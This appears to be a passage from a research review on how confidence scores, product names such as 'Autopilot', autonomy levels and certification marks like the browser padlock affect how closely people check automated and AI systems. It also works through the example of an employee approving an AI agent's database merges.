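A good confidence display should reduce effort on some cases, so a drop in effort doesn't by itself mean the display has failed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured which cases people put less effort into. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with a language model's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. Participants could search the web before answering.

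Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. In a second stage, which compared statements with and without the AI's assessment, showing the assessment reduced time, web searches and use of outside sources by 8% to 11%, but accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Participants spent seven seconds less on a statement with the assessment than without it when the AI gave the statement more than a 75% chance of being true, but only about one second less when the probability was between 25% and 75%.

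This pattern is close to sensible, because checking was worth less when the AI was more certain. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Leaving aside a further prize draw, a check that always found the right answer was worth up to 17.5 cents on a 50:50 statement, but less than one cent on a statement the AI rated 98% likely to be true. The reduced effort also did little damage. Participants' own information became measurably worse only for statements the AI rated as probably false, where relying on it would have given the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

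Participants' overconfidence in their own judgement was a bigger problem than complacency. It led them to overrule the AI too often when it was fairly confident, and they would have done better in those cases by simply following it. Of the statements they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. The experiment shows that people can cut their effort on easy cases and still give a machine too little weight.

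An aviation experiment shows a less reassuring reduction. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and find landing sites for six aircraft at a time. NASA flight-planning software recommended an airport for each aircraft. In some scenarios, it showed only the recommendation and basic details. In others, it added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, and in the rest, it also showed the reasons for the recommendation. For half the aircraft, even the best airport was risky.

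The table gives the share of cases in which pilots looked into other airports.

| What the planner showed | Low-risk aircraft | High-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With success probability | 38% | 76% |
| With probability and reasons | 37% | 78% |

Pilots who saw only a recommendation searched equally hard for low-risk aircraft and for the others. When pilots also saw the probability, they halved their search for the low-risk aircraft but searched just as hard for the others, which is what a good confidence display should encourage.

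The pilots used the probability to decide where to search, but when they had it, they also checked less often whether the data supported the recommendation. Without the probability, they opened the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time. With it, they did so for 28% to 34% of low-risk aircraft and 41% to 44% of high-risk ones, and the difference between the two risk groups was too small to rule out chance. The written reasons made almost no difference to their checking, although average trust was highest when pilots received them. The drop in checking therefore seems to come from the probability.

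It is unknown whether the pilots lost anything by checking less, because the planner always recommended the best airport according to its own calculation and there were no planted errors to miss. If the weather data had been out of date, the probability would have been wrong too, and pilots would have needed the checks they were making less often.

### Advice that includes a verdict

In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a display that described the icing condition with one that told pilots how to respond. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, nine with each display and nine with no decision aid. Sarter and Schroeder call the descriptive version a "status display", but it showed the condition of the aircraft, not the trust or certification status of the aid.

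Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who receives a description still has to work out the response and may notice while doing so that the description doesn't fit, whereas a command lets her skip that step. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but recent experiments with AI have found a similar pattern.

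In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Nine groups each got a different kind of help from an AI fact-checker, and a tenth group worked alone. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only about 60% of these, so people who followed it could often go wrong.

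Only a list of search results and quotations, shown without the AI fact-checker's verdict, improved people's overall accuracy. On claims the fact-checker had judged correctly, people with this list were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On claims it had misjudged, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the verdict with a confidence score did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's evidence and reasoning to the verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but caused the worst over-reliance when it was wrong.

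People still followed the fact-checker's verdicts too often when the display labelled them as low-confidence. One reason may be that nearly every verdict in the experiment carried that label. The researchers had removed all the sentences on which the fact-checker was more than 75% confident, so the remaining scores gave people little help in telling good verdicts from bad. A wider range of scores might have worked better.

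When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and raters who saw the full display with verdict and confidence were less accurate than people working alone. A display that helps newcomers can therefore reduce their accuracy once they are better at the task than the machine.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document with help from either retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both made people more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. The explanations, which also recommended a decision, increased reliance, and people who got them were worse at detecting the AI's errors. The passages reduced reliance, and people who used them tended to reject some correct answers.

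Evidence can also mislead people. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled studies and reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer. Showing the employee the two customer records side by side would be safer than showing her the words "Recommended: merge", provided she reads the records.

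### Learning to read a miscalibrated score

The researchers in the Wikipedia experiment had calibrated the AI's probabilities, so participants could take them at face value. Many AI systems are overconfident, and the answers they give with 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) investigated whether people can learn to correct for this.

The study's 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a question about coloured dots, with a confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The dots gave no clue, so the score was the only useful information. For some participants the AI's scores were sensible, for some it was overconfident or underconfident, and for others it was more often right when its confidence was low. The AI was right half the time in every group, and participants learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials.

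With the overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The groups with sensible and underconfident scores improved by similar amounts. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. Accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its participants never learned to use the scores well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

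Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for how a person converts the reported confidence, c, into a belief, v, about the chance that the AI is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its reported confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she treats the reported score as accurate. The average initial b was 0.60, so participants treated a reported 50% as about 65%. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. With the overconfident AI, the average b fell to −1.9, so participants treated a reported 50% as about 13%. They had also become more sensitive to differences between scores, so they still accepted answers with very high confidence.

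People can therefore correct a consistent bias in about ten minutes under ideal conditions. The database employee works under worse conditions. If she skipped the high-confidence requests, she would get little feedback on them, and overconfidence does the most harm on those requests. The experiment's confidence scores were also unusually informative, since a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

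### Telling people about a model's limits

A developer can also warn people in advance about the kinds of case a model handles badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such warnings on 418 people in the UK who evaluated an AI system for detecting skin cancer. Each person saw 15 cases with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the image regions that had influenced it. Participants first received one of five introductions. One gave no examples, and three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole could greatly change the AI's prediction.

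Only the introduction about limits showed an effect on how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance, and that effect was inconsistent. The researchers compared ratings with six measures of performance, including accuracy and the share of melanomas the AI detected. After adjusting for differences between participants, they found that people who had learned about the limits differed from those who had seen no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust in individual predictions and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ. It also made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions.

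The 15 cases each person saw appeared to matter far more than the introductions. They accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap between people's case ratings and the AI's performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on the quality of the predictions they saw. But the size of the effect may be partly an artefact, because the AI was more accurate on some sets of cases than on others. The gap would therefore vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The sets accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

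Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, whereas participants in the dots experiment learned quickly. A likely reason for the difference is that the skin-cancer participants never found out which predictions were right. Every measure was a self-report, so the study can't show whether a warning about blurred photographs would make people look more carefully at them. That would be the most useful effect of such a warning, because a person can apply the warning to particular cases.

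### When does the information direct checking?

An organisation can use confidence scores to direct checking without showing them to anyone. It accepts the machine's answer when confidence is high and sends the other cases to a person. In the Wikipedia experiment, this method was right 74.7% of the time when people judged the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's probabilities, and 74.9% when they saw them. When people saw the probability for every statement and made all the decisions themselves, accuracy was 72.3%. It was 72.5% when the display was simplified to only three possible probabilities. Most of the benefit came from choosing which statements to send to a person, and fine detail in the display added almost nothing.

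Jain and colleagues achieved 89.3% accuracy by sending the 280 low-confidence sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the people also received search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The type of help matters in such a system because people see mostly cases that are hard for the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, on which the AI was wrong 76 times. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time, even though they were consulted because the model was unsure.

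The figures from Jain and colleagues also show that a supervisor who checked only low-confidence sentences would have missed more than half of the AI's errors, even though its confidence scores were fairly well calibrated. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences and 8% of the rest, so a check on a low-confidence sentence was about five times as likely to find an error. But the other group was so much larger that it contained about 125 of the 236 errors, and nobody checked them.

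A display helps a supervisor choose what to check when its scores differ between right and wrong outputs, she can inspect evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's verdict, and she finds out often enough whether the scores were right. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had two of these advantages, since the confidence display changed with the situation and the aircraft's response soon showed whether the advice had worked. If the score barely varies, or is high for many of the wrong outputs, a supervisor who trusts it will mostly check less without choosing any better what to check. An overall reliability figure can only correct a mistaken belief about how much checking the agent needs, which saves effort if she was checking too much and catches more errors if she was checking too little.

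The safest way for the database employee to use a confidence display would be to open every low-confidence merge and keep checking a random sample of the others. Checking is worthwhile when more than one in 200 requests contains an error, so if the sample exceeded that rate, the agent's confidence would not be a reason to skip the rest.

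## How does a machine's name or autonomy indicator affect the person watching it?

People may infer from a name such as "Autopilot" how closely they need to watch a machine, even though the name doesn't give an error rate or, as a confidence score can, show which cases to check. Most of the evidence comes from cars, because manufacturers sell similar driver-assistance systems under very different names. These systems are at Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

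### One car under two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system to use Cadillac's Super Cruise, after covering every logo on the car. They called the system "AutonoDrive" for half the drivers and "DriveAssist" for the other half. The drivers learned about it from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road, then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

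Both versions of the training covered the same basic safety information and contained nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The AutonoDrive booklet described a "self-driving" system that "takes the stress out of driving", and showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head. The DriveAssist booklet described "a driver assistance technology" that "does not work reliably in all conditions", and showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator read the limitations quickly and in a flat tone. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment can't show how much of any difference came from the name.

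After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers chose the correct description of their role. They knew they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the two groups had very different beliefs about what the car would do.

| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving, expected the car to avoid a vehicle moving into their lane from alongside | 42% | 4% |
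| After driving, believed the car responded to vehicles at its sides | 56% | 16% |
| Before driving, more willing to hold a phone and talk with the system on | 45% | 13% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel after an unexpected disengagement | 23% | 6% |

The false belief about vehicles at the sides is the clearest result, because both sets of materials had explained that the car responded only to vehicles in front. The difference in phone use is harder to interpret, because the DriveAssist booklet's passage on the driver's duty included an instruction not to use a hand-held device that was missing from the matching AutonoDrive passage.

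The figures for hands and feet show drivers' confidence rather than their attention. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and a driver with folded arms may be watching the road closely. The car's camera also triggered an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds.

The unexpected disengagement comes closest to a test of vigilance. Near the end of the road, the car left the area in which Super Cruise works. It beeped, a light on the steering wheel flashed red, and the system stopped steering without advance notice. The planned analysis used a cut-off of four seconds and found no significant difference between the names (p = 0.22), although the difference at five seconds looks large (23% and 6%). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the experiment, reports the five-second result in a fact sheet of the same title without mentioning the four-second result.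 The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut some of the longest responses short, and some drivers may have been waiting for that instruction. The presentation clearly changed what people believed, but its effect on how quickly they noticed a failure remains uncertain.

How drivers were trained did affect these responses. Those who had watched a researcher demonstrate the system on the road were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. They had seen the system work, whereas the life-support trainees who became more watchful had seen their aid miss faults.

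### Why a drive did not correct the beliefs

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in all eight collision scenarios the researchers asked about. Afterwards, the groups differed in only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the scenarios, while the AutonoDrive group did not become any less confident. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

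Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems that had a more encouraging result. Its 51 participants read an accurate, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, and their beliefs about the system became more accurate over three drives. Those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least. The Maryland drivers spent half an hour on a quiet road in dry daylight, and rarely met a situation that could have corrected their beliefs. A misleading name may therefore leave people with lasting false beliefs where failures are rare, because they have few chances to discover the mistake.

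Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator experiment with stronger evidence about behaviour. Drivers given introductory material designed to promote trust spent more time looking away from the road than drivers given material designed to lower it. They were also slower to take over in an emergency and more likely to crash. But the experiment simulated a Level 3 car, which drivers don't have to watch until it alerts them to take over. It also varied the whole introduction, not only a name.

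### What does the name do by itself?

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested the effect of the name alone in a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver heard the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and judged which activities would be safe with each system on. The interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe what the systems did.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. The names were randomly assigned, so the name probably caused these differences, together with anything drivers already associated with it, such as news about Tesla.

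The drivers' answers did not match what the systems could do. Of the five, only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, yet at most a third of drivers thought this was safe when they heard its name. So names can lead people to underestimate some systems and overestimate others.

Tesla rejected the survey, telling the technology news site Digital Trends that the answers did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. It added that anyone opposed to the name Autopilot should presumably also oppose the name "automobile". The first objection is fair, because few of the people surveyed had driven a car with a Level 2 system. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports that the company had commissioned its own online survey of German owners after regulators there called the name misleading, and announced that 98% of respondents understood what Autopilot could and could not do.

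Later evidence suggests owners can know the official limits and still disregard them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Of these, 42% of Autopilot users, 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. This is consistent with Tesla's 98%, since almost all the drivers in Maryland also knew their duty, but many were wrong about the car.

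However, the owner survey is weak evidence about the effect of the name itself. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot, but its users were the most comfortable. It lets them take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise users were also over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35. With so many differences, the survey can't show what any of these drivers would have done if their car's system had a different name.

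### Signals that show what the car is doing now

A dashboard also has indicators that change when the automation does, so they can alert the driver when she needs to act. In the second study IIHS reported in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes with the Drive Pilot system. A steering-wheel icon was green while the car was steering and grey when road conditions had made it stop steering. Another icon was green when the car detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it did not. Half the volunteers first received a brief explanation of the icons.

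Almost everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle or adjusted its speed. Most struggled when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range, and the explanation didn't solve this. Most untrained people also had trouble recognising that the car had stopped steering. Many trained volunteers recognised it but often couldn't explain why it had happened, so they would have had difficulty predicting when it would happen again.

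A grey steering-wheel icon means the driver must now steer, but it is easy to overlook, like the automation's misses in the monitoring experiments. The volunteers also had an advantage over real drivers because the researchers asked them directly whether each feature was active.

Reusing a name for a different kind of system adds to the confusion. Mercedes once used the name Drive Pilot for a system that required the driver to monitor the road and has since used it for one that does not, so the name can now refer to either.

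### What happened when regulators objected

In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced that it had adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. Tesla had also advertised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

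Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. Electrek adds that this pushed owners towards Full Self-Driving, which was moving to a subscription of 99 dollars a month. Because the product changed along with the name, a later change in how closely Tesla drivers watch the road could not be attributed to the name alone.

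Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" doesn't remove the claim that the car drives itself. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. If so, "(Supervised)" contradicts the rest of the name, and people have to decide which to believe.

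In *What Does It Mean?*, Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) measured how people in the UK interpret both versions. Their survey for the Department for Transport asked 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 how much attention a driver needs to pay when various features are on. The correct answer for the five names below was "full attention". "Some attention" meant being ready to take over in some situations.

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
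|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

When the name included "(Supervised)", the share of respondents who thought a driver could ignore the road was two-thirds lower. But the share who chose "some attention" was higher by almost as many percentage points, so 44% were wrong about each version. The change is still worthwhile, because someone who expects to take over occasionally is probably safer than someone who expects to do nothing. The survey measured only beliefs, so it can't show whether the label makes anyone watch the road more closely.

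The figures for BlueCruise, Ford's system, show the drawback of a vaguer name. The name misled the fewest people, but it also drew the fewest correct answers, because almost half didn't know what the system required. Not knowing might be safer than being misled if uncertain drivers look up the answer before they use the system, but the survey didn't test this.

People who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature were wrong about Autopilot more often (50%) than people who had not (34%). Those features included parking aids, so the comparison doesn't directly test Tesla's claim about its owners. Among people who said they knew a great deal about cars that drive themselves, 62% were wrong about Autopilot, so a campaign aimed at people who feel uninformed would miss many of those who are mistaken.

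The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised to drive themselves, which is a stricter remedy than adding a clarifying word. Moss and colleagues recommend considering protection for all five names in the table, and even for "Cruise Control". Restricting a misleading term could prevent some false beliefs, but drivers would still need another way to learn what to do.

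### Autonomy levels for AI agents

SAE's levels classify cars by what the automation does, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents by the role of the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, so a highly capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every action, and a simple one can have a lot. The five levels could look like this for the agent that maintains the customer database.

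| Level | User's role | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the clean-up herself and asks the agent for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the records with the agent and can take over its share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs permission, for instance to delete records |
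| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

The employee who receives the request to merge 400 pairs is at level 4. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how to keep people in this role from approving actions carelessly. If she approves every request without reading it, she is in effect an observer, although the agent's design hasn't changed. The level therefore describes the supervision the designer intended, which may differ from what the agent receives.

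Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, so it would need renewal if, for example, the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing databases.

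The developer would store the certificate in the agent's metadata, mainly for other developers and agents to read, but a company could easily show it to the employee next to the approve button. It might mislead her there, because "Certified: level 4" sounds better than "Certified: level 2", although the higher level means that the agent does more without her. The certificate also doesn't show how often the agent is right. A level 4 certificate could give her confidence that the agent will ask before deleting records, but not that the deletions it proposes are correct.

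The proposed way of measuring the levels could create another problem because it mixes autonomy with competence. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increase the user's involvement until the agent's success rate passed a threshold. The level would depend on how much involvement the agent needed to reach that threshold. An agent that carries on alone but often fails could therefore receive a lower level than one that carries on alone and succeeds, and a supervisor might wrongly conclude that the failing agent asks for help more often. Feng and colleagues present both the certificates and the evaluation as early proposals and have not tested how either affects users.

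### Telling people what to do instead of what the machine can do

An employee who sees the label "Autonomous agent" may infer that the agent seldom needs her, assume that errors are unlikely, and check less. The label "You approve each deletion" describes her duty rather than the machine's power, so it gives her no reason to change her estimate of how likely errors are. It may still make her check more if she had assumed that someone else was checking, or if she now expects to answer for an uncaught error. She also doesn't have to work out her task from a technical description, which the car surveys show many people do badly.

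In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested labels describing the driver's duties on 37 employees of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, none of whom worked in its automotive engineering division. The participants watched videos of dashboard displays for seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode" and, for most systems, a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names like those in car marketing, such as "Premium Cruise", and no reminders.

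The group with descriptive names and reminders answered 73% of the questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. The advantage was especially clear for a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving, where people can easily assume that they don't have to keep watching because their hands are free. But the group was not clearly better at judging which activities were allowed, such as napping or watching a film. It scored 53% on those questions, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Names and reminders also changed together, so this experiment, like the one in Maryland, can't separate their effects.

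A 2022 study by Tinga and colleagues, which Czupi and Shi summarise, compared two displays more directly. One showed how capable the automation was, and the other showed what the driver had to do or was allowed to do. People found the capability display easier to understand and use, but the task display gave them a clearer idea of which activities were allowed. This suggests that a supervisor may need both kinds of information.

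A label that reminds people of their duty may not be enough, because it can correct a mistaken idea of their role without correcting a mistaken idea of what the machine can do. Nearly all the drivers in Maryland knew that they had to watch the road, but many in the AutonoDrive group still expected the car to deal with hazards it couldn't handle.

None of these studies tested whether a duty label leads people to catch more errors than a capability label does, in cars or with AI agents. A direct test could give four groups of employees the same merge requests, including some planted bad ones. Each group's prompt would include "Autonomous agent", "You are the only person checking these merges", both, or neither. Comparing how many bad and sound merges each group stopped would show whether either label changed how well employees told the two apart or only how readily they objected.

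Such a test should also consider how much checking the employee can realistically do, because a duty label can expose her to blame without making supervision possible. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, people read about a crash in a partially automated car. They accepted that the driver had become less aware and less able to intervene, but still blamed mainly the driver, even when the cause was unintentional mind-wandering. Adding "You are responsible for checking" to a request for 400 merges would make the employee easier to blame for a bad merge, but it wouldn't give her time to open the records.

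## Do certification marks outside AI make people check less?

A carmaker chooses a name like "Autopilot" itself, but a certification mark is supposed to mean that a certifying body has checked the product against a standard. The mark's effect on checking depends on whether people notice it, what they think it means and how they act on it. The database employee might never notice the words "Verified agent". She might think they mean that the agent's merges are correct, when an administrator has only approved the agent for use. Or she might understand them and still open fewer records, because somebody has already dealt with part of the risk. A clearer explanation would help her only if she had misread the badge. Research on web browsers, medicine bottles and cockpits offers some evidence about each outcome.

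### What people thought the padlock meant

Browsers began displaying a padlock beside some web addresses in the 1990s. It means that the site uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that outsiders can't read or alter what passes between the user and the site, but it doesn't show whether the site is honest. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) explains that a site's owner can get the basic type of certificate cheaply by proving control of the web address. A criminal who registers an address that resembles a bank's can get one too.

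Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. When asked what the padlock meant, 11% chose only a secure connection. Another 59% chose a secure connection along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other kinds of protection, such as protection from phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

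Earlier in the survey, each person looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and explained how they judged it. Some pictures showed the padlock, some showed a neutral settings icon in its place, and some showed no icon. The table gives the share of people who would probably have continued with an order.

| Picture | Everyone | People who mentioned the padlock or its absence | People who mentioned neither |
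|---|---|---|---|
| With padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 61% |

Most people in both groups did not mention the padlock, and among them it made almost no difference to whether they trusted the shop. The difference was very large among people who mentioned the padlock or its absence, although some of them may have distrusted the shop for another reason and then cited the missing padlock to justify it. Among people who mentioned seeing the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

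The researchers then showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which described the connection as secure. Of the people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, 78% were now willing to order. This was a fact about the connection, not the shop's honesty, so putting it in words did not stop people from drawing the wrong conclusion. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues are more optimistic about such panels because a panel has room for a precise explanation.

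These answers concern a picture of a shop, and people may pay more attention to a padlock when a researcher asks them about trust. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues summarise two experiments that measured what people did. In 2007, Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock during simulated online banking, and every participant still entered a password. In 2019, Ma and colleagues found that more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser displayed signs of HTTPS. The 2019 result is the best evidence that a misread mark can reduce vigilance, because more participants missed an actual deception when the mark was present.

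### Why Google retired the padlock

The padlock also became less informative as more sites used encryption. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites.

Suppose that one in ten links in a batch of unexpected emails leads to a phishing site. If the padlock appeared on 14% of honest sites and 1% of phishing sites, a linked site with a padlock would have a 0.8% chance of being a phishing site, down from 10%. If it appeared on 95% of honest sites and 90% of phishing sites, the chance would fall only to 9.5%. Someone who learned to trust the padlock under the first set of numbers would make a serious mistake by still trusting it under the second, although its technical meaning had not changed.

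Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because many users misunderstood it, but the 11% figure comes from research in 2021. In May 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with the settings icon that September. Chrome would still mark unencrypted sites as insecure, so users would see a warning on those sites instead of a reassuring sign on almost every page. In a trial, people with the new icon opened the site's settings more often and expressed no confusion. The announcement gives no evidence that they became harder to deceive.

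### A badge that few people used

Some companies pay for an extended-validation certificate, which requires a certificate authority to verify the legal identity of the business behind a site. Verification can take weeks. Browsers used to display the verified company name beside the web address. Unlike the padlock, the name let users check who they were dealing with.

Thompson and colleagues tested whether anyone relied on this badge. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid it from 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. Both groups saw the padlock, so the experiment measured only the badge's additional effect.

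| Behaviour on sites with the certificate | Badge visible | Badge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Visits in which the user opened the security panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People who saw the badge opened the panel far more often, but they rarely did anything once it was open. They may have been curious about the badge or clicked it by accident because it was large. One of the 20 most popular sites with these certificates clearly lost visits when the badge disappeared, but that measure did not account for differences in how much people browsed overall.

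If the badge had made people noticeably less careful, people who couldn't see it should have hesitated more before submitting forms. The experiment was large enough that a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in form submissions is unlikely. But it covered genuine sites, so it can't show how many people would have noticed a fake one. Without the badge, people might also have become more careful in ways that Chrome didn't record, such as choosing a throwaway password.

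A survey of 1,242 people in the US and UK supports the view that most people overlook the badge. Respondents saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and for some of them the badge showed the wrong country code, such as Russia's. The code made no measurable difference to how comfortable they felt logging in. No more than 8% of any group remarked on it, and no more than 2% gave the badge as a reason for feeling comfortable.

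Making a mark more prominent doesn't ensure that people use it well. In an earlier laboratory study by Sobey and colleagues, none of 28 participants noticed the badge in the Firefox browser. Half noticed a redesigned version, but few seemed to base any decision on it. Relying on the badge could also have misled people. One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another obtained one for a "Stripe, Inc." registered in a different state from the well-known payments company.

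The database employee might overlook her badge because it, too, looks the same on every request and never requires her to do anything. But an approval prompt contains much less than a web page, so a badge next to the approve button may be harder to miss.

### Did safety caps make parents careless?

A child-resistant cap is a physical safeguard, not a certification mark, so it can protect a child even if nobody thinks about it. But parents who believe the cap has solved the problem may take less care. The economist W. Kip Viscusi called this the *lulling effect* in a 1984 paper, and Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reproduces the paper's conclusion.

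In 1972, the US government began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. Viscusi found no significant effect on the trend in aspirin poisonings. Meanwhile, the yearly rate of painkiller poisonings among children under five rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 between 1971 and 1980. Rising sales explained part of this increase, but not an upward shift after 1972 that accounted for 47% of it, or about 0.19 poisonings per 1,000 children. Viscusi estimated that this shift amounted to 3,500 extra poisonings a year, which Wichita Liberty wrongly describes as deaths.

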